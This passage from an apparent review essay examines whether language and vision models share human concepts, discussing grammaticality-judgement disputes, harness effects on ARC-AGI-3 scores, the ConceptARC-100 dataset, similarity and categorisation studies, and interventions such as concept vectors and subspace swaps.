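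They also pointed out that people had pressed one of two keys, while the models had answered freely. When they gave four models the same prompt that people had seen, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in three of them. The two older models still did little better than chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people.

In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) answered that people had judged single sentences, whereas the new test compared pairs of sentences. They argued that if a model's probabilities reflect grammar, a probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best threshold classified only 58–60% of the sentences correctly, about the same as in the original study. They added that fewer than half of the sentences in the new test came from the original one, and that nobody had tested people on the pairs.

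The threshold test seems unfair because the probability of a sentence falls with every word. A long grammatical sentence will usually be less probable than a short ungrammatical one such as "Cats sleeps", so a model with a perfect sense of grammar could do badly. But Leivada and colleagues are right that the pairs show only that the models' predictions are sensitive to grammar, not that the models could use this sensitivity to judge a sentence when asked, as people can.

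The test with identical prompts is closer to a fair comparison, but its scoring is disputed. The models were supposed to answer C for correct or N for incorrect, but one answered "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and Hu and colleagues counted this as correct. Leivada and colleagues doubt that anyone would accept such an answer from a person. A single example doesn't show how much such answers raised the scores.

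A model can also score higher than people without judging sentences as they do. Hu and colleagues note that 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study classed as ungrammatical. A model that rejected all of these sentences would get a better score but agree less with those participants.

The models in this exchange date from 2022 and 2023, and current ones would probably give much better explicit judgements. The argument is still useful because it distinguishes a concept's influence on a model's predictions from the model's ability to apply that concept on request, and *same use* requires both.

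### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Auxiliary demands still affect the strongest models. The clearest recent case is ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version of ARC. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes simple games played on a 64 by 64 grid with up to 16 colours. The solver takes one action at a time and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The games again rely on core knowledge, including the difference between inside and outside. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, leading models scored below 1%.

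The score measures efficiency by comparing the number of actions taken on each level with the median among people who completed it. ARC Prize reports that people can solve every game, but the average person wouldn't necessarily score 100%. OpenAI has estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the unpublished games with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model receives at each step. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

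With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserved Astra's private reasoning between requests and condensed the conversation when it grew too long. The table shows the scores at each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
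|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline figures were measured at different levels of effort. At maximum effort, the figures are 62.7% and 98.6%. The small differences within the right-hand column probably mean little, since ARC Prize runs each test only once.

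OpenAI had already explained why the harness might matter so much. In July it published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record became too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra supports the explanation.

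But lost reasoning may not be the whole cause. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra should have had little private reasoning to lose, yet it still did far better with the Provider Adapter. A better record of the game may also have helped.

The 62.7% figure measures how well Astra plays when it has to decide for itself what to write down. It is also the right figure for comparing models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. But 62.7% is not an upper limit on the game rules Astra can understand, because Astra worked out nearly all of them when it could remember more.

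The figure of 99.9% shows that Astra, with this way of managing its memory, can learn these games in about as few actions as people who complete them, or fewer. In one respect this condition is closer to the human one, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago without having to write it down. ARC Prize says that it tries to use exactly the same procedure for people and AI, but because of this difference the same procedure can place an extra demand on a model. But people remember only parts of a long game, and the Provider Adapter may preserve more than they would.

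A harness can also supply part of the solution. In an experiment reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That harness evidently contained strategies specific to the game, so the 97.1% is little evidence of how well the model itself understood the game. The Provider Adapter contains no information about any game. It improves a model's memory, but the model still has to work out the rules.

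The harness doesn't explain all the earlier failures either. Even with OpenAI's preferred settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games. Without the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 62.7% compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, so most of the improvement must be due to the model.

Whether memory counts as an auxiliary demand depends on what the test is for. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure exploring, planning and learning over many steps, and deciding what to remember is arguably part of that. But memory is an auxiliary demand if the goal is to find out whether a model understands containment.

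### What would count as a real failure

If advocates can explain every failure by some auxiliary demand, no test could show that a model lacks a concept. Millière and Rathkopf come close to allowing this when they define competence as the capacity to succeed under fair testing conditions, meaning conditions in which no auxiliary factor interferes. They exclude lucky successes, but someone could still call conditions unfair whenever a model fails. Millière and Rathkopf want experiments to settle whether an auxiliary factor interfered, so an advocate has to say before the experiment which demand is responsible and how the model should perform without it.

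Suppose an advocate claims that the model in the invented example fails large puzzles only because it misreads and miscopies cells. She should be willing to predict the following:

- If the model only has to copy the 20 by 20 images, it will get about 34% of them completely right. If it copies 90% correctly but still solves only 34% of the puzzles, copying errors explain little of its failure.
- Its score will rise to about 83% on 6 by 7 grids, and higher still if it receives them as text.
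- Its wrong grids will have errors scattered everywhere, including in the walls of the box. If nearly all the wrong cells are red cells that should have disappeared, the problem is more likely to be the rule.
- On small grids given as text, it will do as well with four separate boxes around a red cell as with one box.

The last prediction matters most because it tests the concept after ruling out the alternative explanation for failure. If the model copies small text grids perfectly but keeps the red cell between four boxes, the advocate should accept this as evidence that the model lacks the human concept of being inside.

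Some of the explanations in this debate have been tested this way. For example, the claim that poor counting caused the failures on letter-string analogies held up fairly well for some models but not for Claude 3.5.

Advocates also need to check that models without the concept can't do well on an easier version of the task. Hu and Frank's small models did better when they could choose between answers, but any model could have gained some of that improvement by guessing.

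### Competent by other means

A model may not share the human concept even when auxiliary demands fully explain its failures. Millière and Rathkopf's argument is about competence. They describe a model that adds by an unusual method, and it would be a mistake to deny that it can add because people add differently. Whether it shares the human concept of addition is a separate question, and the answer depends on what it means to share a concept.

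If the model's method gives the right sum for all numbers, its answers match people's except where people make mistakes. To have the *same use*, it would also have to match them in other tasks, such as explaining why a sum is wrong or recognising that a story about apples calls for addition. It could do all of that and still lack the *same organisation*. The difference in method is therefore relevant to whether the model is organised as people are, but it is chauvinism to cite that difference as evidence that the model can't add.

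A model can also be competent by a standard that people don't follow. In the study by Morosi and colleagues, the models that applied strict logic to every "if" were correct by the standard of a logic textbook, but they would often mislead someone who relied on them to interpret everyday offers.

Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games are a less clear case. ARC Prize found that Astra recorded its plans in a compact notation of its own, such as `extend8 to3`, which means changing the length of a mechanism with colour number 8. Few people would describe a game this way, but an unfamiliar notation can still express a familiar concept. This one represents the mechanism as one object that persists while its length changes, and persistent objects are among the notions that Chollet built ARC around.

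We can test whether a different method amounts to a different concept by looking for cases where its answers differ from people's. The four-direction rule fails this test because it disagrees with people about four boxes, while a method that traces paths to the edge of the grid agrees with them. If the path-tracing method also agreed with people about gaps, round outlines and coins in cups, its answers would give no reason to think it amounts to a different concept.

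## What a model's internal representations add

Two models could answer every question about boxes, gaps, round outlines and coins in cups as people do, even if only one had the *same organisation* as people. Their answers could not distinguish them, so researchers have to examine their internal states.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which anyone with the model's weights can record. Researchers often compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They can then check whether cases that people group together also have similar lists in the model.

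Closeness isn't enough, because a model's internal states may contain information that the model doesn't use. Researchers therefore also change a state and check whether the model's answer changes. Outsiders can't examine or change the internal states of the leading commercial models, whose weights are secret, so most of the evidence comes from weaker models.

### New tasks for ConceptARC's concepts

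Mondorf and colleagues examined models' internal states on ARC-style puzzles. Their dataset, ConceptARC-100, appeared in November 2026 and contains 1,600 new tasks, 100 for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts. A program builds each task from three parts. The layout is the starting scene, such as a hollow yellow rectangle with red cells around it. The selector picks out part of the scene, such as the objects inside the rectangle. The action changes that part, for example by turning it green. With a different selector, the same action can produce a task about "above and below".

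Each task has three demonstrations and ten test inputs. The team checked every task by hand and corrected the 6.2% that a reviewer found inconsistent or ambiguous. A person who didn't know which concept each task was meant to test chose the intended one from the list of 16 for 96.75% of the tasks.

The researchers tested eight pretrained models with public weights and two small networks that they trained only on the new tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct grids for some of them.

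| Solver | Parameters | Public ConceptARC | ConceptARC-100 | "Inside and outside" in ConceptARC-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 86.7 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 79.0 | 58.0 | 61.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 74.9 | 45.4 | 33.8 |
| Mean of the eight pretrained models | | 54.4 | 31.2 | 28.3 |
| Vision model, trained from scratch | 18 million | not tested | 17.6 | 38.5 |
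| Tiny Recursive Model, trained from scratch | 7 million | not tested | 7.4 | 13.6 |

Mondorf and colleagues judged, without testing people, that the new tasks were no harder than the old ones, so they suspect that some models had trained on the public set. But the drop varies widely between concepts. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 91% to 33% on "count" and from 96% to 36% on "same and different", but only from 79% to 77% on "complete shape". All the old tasks had been public for the same time, so recall alone doesn't easily explain these differences, though a model might rely on recall more for concepts it handles poorly. The researchers suggest that the new counting tasks may be more complex, because they show the count as coloured bars on top of the input grid.

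Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten test grids on 93.2% of tasks but all ten on only 23.2%. Occasional mistakes in applying the right rule may explain part of that gap, since a solver with the right rule and a 10% chance of a mistake on each grid would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

The small vision model, which Hu and colleagues had trained on the original ARC, solved all ten grids on only 2% of tasks when it learned from three demonstrations of each. When the researchers retrained it with 24 demonstrations per task, it got 77.4% of the grids right and solved all ten on 58.3% of tasks, more than any pretrained model they tested. The comparison is uneven because the pretrained models saw three demonstrations and weren't trained on the tasks. As on the original ARC, though, the small model reached its scores without having learned anything from human language.

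### How the models group the tasks

To find out how a model groups the tasks, Mondorf and colleagues recorded its state just after it read the third demonstration, when it should have enough information to work out the rule. For each task, they averaged this state over eight sets of demonstrations. They then calculated the *separation probability*, the chance that a task lies closer to another task with the same label than to one with a different label. A value of 50% means the label makes no difference.

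Here is an invented example with three tasks:

| Task | What the solver has to do | Concept | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Turn the objects inside a box green | inside and outside | recolour |
| B | Turn the objects above a line green | above and below | recolour |
| C | Remove the objects inside a box | inside and outside | remove |

Suppose the model's state for A is 0.3 away from its state for B, which has the same operation, and 0.4 away from its state for C, which has the same concept. The comparison counts as a success when the researchers label tasks by operation and as a failure when they label them by concept. Swapping the distances would reverse both results. The separation probability for a label is the share of successes over all such comparisons, averaged so that common labels don't dominate.

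In Qwen3.5-27B, the early layers mainly group tasks by layout. Grouping by operation becomes stronger later and peaks at layer 39, where the separation probabilities are as follows:

| Label | Qwen3.5-27B, layer 39 | Vision model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Concept | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Selector | 57.7% | 54.8% |

Three other pretrained models also grouped tasks most strongly by operation in their middle or later layers, with peaks between 68% and 70%. Mondorf and colleagues conclude that the models form stable abstractions of operations, which they apply across tasks with very different rules and scenes.

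This result could arise because tasks with the same operation may look alike. Recolouring, for example, leaves the number of coloured cells unchanged, while removal reduces it. The researchers repeated the analysis using only comparisons in which the two candidate tasks had the same type of layout and similar grid sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells. The peak fell only from 73.4% to 71.6%. When they measured distances between lists of visual features instead of the model's states, the distances separated the tasks by operation only 60% of the time. This is good evidence that the model's states contain more than those features, though a list of features can't cover every way two puzzles look alike.

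### What the grouping may reflect

Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that their result is correlational. They didn't change any of the states, so they can't tell whether the models use this grouping to solve the puzzles. They suggest testing this by shifting a task's state, for example towards the "remove" tasks, and checking whether the model starts to remove things.

The grouping may also partly reflect how the generator builds tasks. It makes each operation from a reusable piece of code, so tasks with the same operation share a regularity that a network can find. It defines concepts more loosely, with each one only restricting which parts the program may combine. Half of the 16 concepts, such as "copy" and "extend to boundary", mainly restrict the operation, so grouping by operation will produce some grouping by concept. The vision model had no human text to learn from and grouped the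 tasks by operation even more strongly than Qwen3.5-27B did. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that a model acquired human concepts in pretraining.

A task is about "inside and outside" because of which objects change, so containment belongs mainly to the selector. The models' states also separate selectors worst, at 57.7%. But the measure compares whole states, so if a model represented containment in a small part of each state, differences in the rest could hide it.

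It is also unclear how people would group the tasks. The annotator could identify the intended concepts when given a list of 16, but nobody asked people to sort the tasks freely. People might well group all the recolouring puzzles together, in which case a model that groups tasks by operation would match the human grouping.

### Comparing similarity judgements

Other researchers have started from human judgments of similarity. In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Given a strawberry, a fire engine and a banana, someone thinking of food picks the fire engine and someone thinking of colour picks the banana, so many such choices reveal how people group objects. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes the main collection of these choices, THINGS, which has 4.7 million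 from 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million choices from models. These covered less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible sets of three objects, so the researchers scored each object on 66 dimensions chosen to capture the similarities in the models' choices. The dimensions were mostly interpretable, grouped objects much as people do, and matched activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. In a summary of the study, Xinhua (2025) reports that models trained on images as well as text made choices more consistent with people's.

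Du and colleagues call these dimensions the models' object representations, but they derived them from the models' answers. The study is therefore strong evidence about *same use* for judgements of similarity, but only indirect evidence about the models' internal processing. A model could choose like people because it was trained on a lot of text about which objects go together. Researchers can avoid relying on a model's answers by recording a network's internal state for each picture, finding the two most similar states and counting the third object as the network's choice of odd one out, as the brain-in-the-loop study did.

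*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also relied on models' answers. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models rated about 4,400 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales measured emotion or imagery, such as how exciting "flower" is. Others measured how much people experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their torso.

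The researchers then checked whether a model's ratings were further from a person's ratings than another person's were. The table counts the combinations of model and scale for which they found no evidence that the model's were further away.

| Type of scale | No evidence that the model was less similar |
|---|---|
| Emotion, imagery and other non-sensory scales | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

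GPT-4 accounted for most of the successes, including all seven non-sensory scales. Models trained on images also came closer to people on scales related to vision. Xu and colleagues conclude that language alone recovers much of a human concept but little of its connection to movement.

The instructions, at least for the excitement scale, asked the models how "human beings think" each word should rate. A model could answer by predicting people's ratings without having anything like their concept of a flower. A poor match on smell is also ambiguous, because a model could have the concept without the experience of smelling. The paper cites evidence that people born with limited vision respond to colour concepts in much the same way as sighted people.

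### Category boundaries and typical members

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. They recorded each item's internal representation in more than 40 models, then used k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort each model's representations into as many clusters as there were human categories.

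On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the human categories and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, which only assign each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it, came close to the best scores of recent models.

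This makes agreement on categories weak evidence for a shared concept. Word2Vec can't explain what furniture is or decide whether a new object counts as furniture, yet it does nearly as well on this measure as models that can. The likelihood ratio is low because a system that lacks most of what people mean by having a concept is still very likely to pass.

The models did much worse on typicality. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than most other birds, and they rank squash low as a fruit. For most models, people's rankings had a correlation below 0.2 with how close each item was to its category in the model. But the researchers calculated these correlations from the models' input layers, which represent each token the same way in every context. Later layers may match people's rankings better.

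Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress information more aggressively than people do. They score a set of categories as

complexity + β × distortion

where a lower score is better and β sets how much distortion counts. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's representation and the centre of its category. Complexity is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. Eight animals in two groups of four have a complexity of log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 1 bit. In a single group they have a complexity of 0 bits, and in eight groups of one, 3 bits. Large groups are therefore cheap but usually loose.

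The models' clusters score better than the human categories. The researchers take this to mean that models give up nuance for efficiency, while human categories look inefficient because people need them to be flexible. But part of the result may come from the measure, because the k-means algorithm forms clusters to keep this same distortion low. Human categories were not chosen for that purpose, so they would almost inevitably score worse on the same representations. One model's clusters would probably also look inefficient on another model's representations.

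### When representations match but choices don't

A model can resemble people internally and still answer differently. *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* compares more than 200 vision networks with macaques, US adults and children, and members of the Tsimane, an indigenous people of Bolivia. In three tasks, participants had to decide which picture matched a sample. Depending on the task, the match was based on what the pictures showed, how regular a shape was, or a relation between shapes.

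As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' choices, like the monkeys', differed more from those of adults. But the networks' representations shared structure with all the human groups. The researchers found this with representational similarity analysis, which checks whether pairs of items that are similar for one system are also similar for the other. They suggest that the networks and people use overlapping strategies.

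Another explanation is that the analysis picks up broad similarities that these tasks don't depend on. If a set contains animals and tools, that distinction may account for most of the differences between pairs. Two systems that both separate animals from tools will then match well, even if only one can tell whether two shapes are the same. The networks may also represent the relevant relation without using it to choose. Comparing representations can't distinguish between these explanations.

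### Concept vectors

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared the parts of a model that represent a concept with the parts that drive its answers. The study covered seven relations between words, including opposites, synonyms, and cause and effect, in two Llama and two Qwen models. Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation and then a new word, as in "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?". The examples were in English, in another language, or written as multiple-choice questions.

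The researchers looked at attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. A large model has thousands of them, and the researchers used a method called activation patching to find the ones that most affect the answer. They replaced some of a prompt's words to get "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?". They then copied one head's activity from intact prompts into the model's run on this spoiled prompt, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer, "dirty". Adding up the activity of the most effective heads gives a *function vector*.

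They looked for the heads that represent the concept by comparing each head's activity on every pair of prompts. A head scored well if its activity was similar whenever two prompts used the same relation, even in different formats. Adding up the activity of the highest-scoring heads gives a *concept vector*.

The two groups of heads were almost entirely different. In each of the four models, no head was in the top five of both groups, and in the larger Llama model only six heads were in both groups' top 100. The function vector for a relation from open-ended prompts was also nearly at right angles to the one for the same relation from multiple-choice prompts.

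The researchers then tested both kinds of vector on prompts that mixed English opposites with French translations. In one example the new word was "salty". With no vector added, the larger Llama model favoured a French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows which token gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added a vector for "opposite".

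| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French, open-ended | start of a French opposite, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| English, multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The concept vector transferred the relation between question formats, while the function vector transferred the format as well. This is some of the best evidence that a language model has a representation of a relation that is largely independent of the question's format, and that this representation can affect its answers.

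Over all seven relations, though, concept vectors had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched. They also had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, whereas function vectors could get the model to start the task. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that models mostly solve these tasks by means tied to the format, although they also form the more abstract representation. If so, the models meet only part of the standard for *same organisation*, because the states that group cases as people do aren't the main cause of their answers.

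That conclusion depends on patching one head at a time. If several heads carry the same information, restoring any one of them may make little difference, even though the model relies on them together. The researchers suggest that the concept heads may detect the relation and pass it on to the heads that carry out the task, or may be a backup that the model rarely needs.

In their earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), Llama sometimes formed the right concept vector and still gave a wrong answer, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean the model failed to recognise the relation.

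That paper also looked for concept vectors for "previous" and "next" and found no stable ones. The model's states depended on the list, such as the alphabet or the days of the week, or on whether the items were words or letters. This fits the results on letter-string analogies, where models did worse with shuffled alphabets and symbols than with the ordinary alphabet. But "next" covered two different tasks, naming the day after Monday and finding the item to the right of a star in a row. People use the same word for both, though they may not treat them as one concept either. The method would also miss a representation that isn't a simple direction in the model's states.

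### Swapping one concept for another

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) intervened on a larger part of the model's state. In their main task, a reverse dictionary, a model reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and has to produce "moon". In the middle and late layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, they found what they call a conceptual subspace, a set of directions along which the states for different concepts kept much the same arrangement from layer to layer.

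They then replaced the description with a wrong one and restored only the part of the original state that lay in the subspace. They measured the effect as

share recovered = (log p_restored − log p_wrong) / (log p_original − log p_wrong)

where p is the probability of the right word in each condition. At the best layer, the share was 98%. Removing the subspace at the layers where it mattered most cut the probability of the right word to about a third or less, but the model could often still answer, so it must have had other routes.

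In another test, the researchers took the difference between the model's internal states for two concepts in one prompt. They adjusted this difference to fit a second prompt with different examples, then added it to the model's state there. This shifted the model's answer from one concept to the other almost as well as a difference taken from the second prompt itself. The arrangement of concepts therefore carried over from one set of examples to another, and the model used it.

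The comparison with a random subspace of the same size is less impressive than it looks. The researchers built their subspace from the directions in which the states for different words vary most, so it was bound to contain much of the information about which word to produce, while random directions contain little information of any kind. In the main task, the prompts differed only in their examples and always had the form of a description followed by a word, so transfer between them is a weaker test than transfer to a multiple-choice format would be.

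A concept should also affect the conclusions a model draws. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (November 2026), a study of models that process images and text, tests this by replacing the representation of one concept with that of another. Suppose a picture shows something from France and researchers swap in the representation of Japan. If the model only says "Japan" when asked for the country, they may have just made that word more likely. If it also says "Tokyo" when asked for the capital, the change has affected its further reasoning. One of the interventions changed both answers to match the new country, even though the researchers had excluded the names of capitals when choosing which directions in the model's representations to change. But the results depended on which directions the researchers changed and how, so a failed swap might only mean that they used the wrong method.

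The same change can even have opposite effects in different contexts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports an intervention meant to make a model treat statements as factual. It worked roughly as expected with an empty prompt and after a conversation about consciousness, but after a conversation about chakras it made the model answer as though the statements were not factual. A representation that researchers identify in short test prompts may therefore not play the same role elsewhere.

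### An intervention on "inside"

None of these studies altered a model's representation of containment, but their methods could test it. Researchers could record a model's states for many pairs of sentences such as "the coin is in the cup" and "the coin is beside the cup", and average the differences. They could then add this average to the model's state for a red cell outside the box in the box puzzle. If the model then kept that cell, something it had learned from sentences about cups would be affecting its answer about grids.

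The change might make the model more likely to keep any cell. To check, the researchers would need a second puzzle in which the red cells inside the box disappear and the ones outside stay. There, the same change should make the model delete the cell. It should also not affect answers about the cell's colour, and a random change of the same size should not make the model keep the cell in the first puzzle or delete it in the second. Passing all of these checks would be hard for a model with separate procedures for boxes and cups. Failing them would be weaker evidence, because the model might represent containment in a way that one added direction can't capture.
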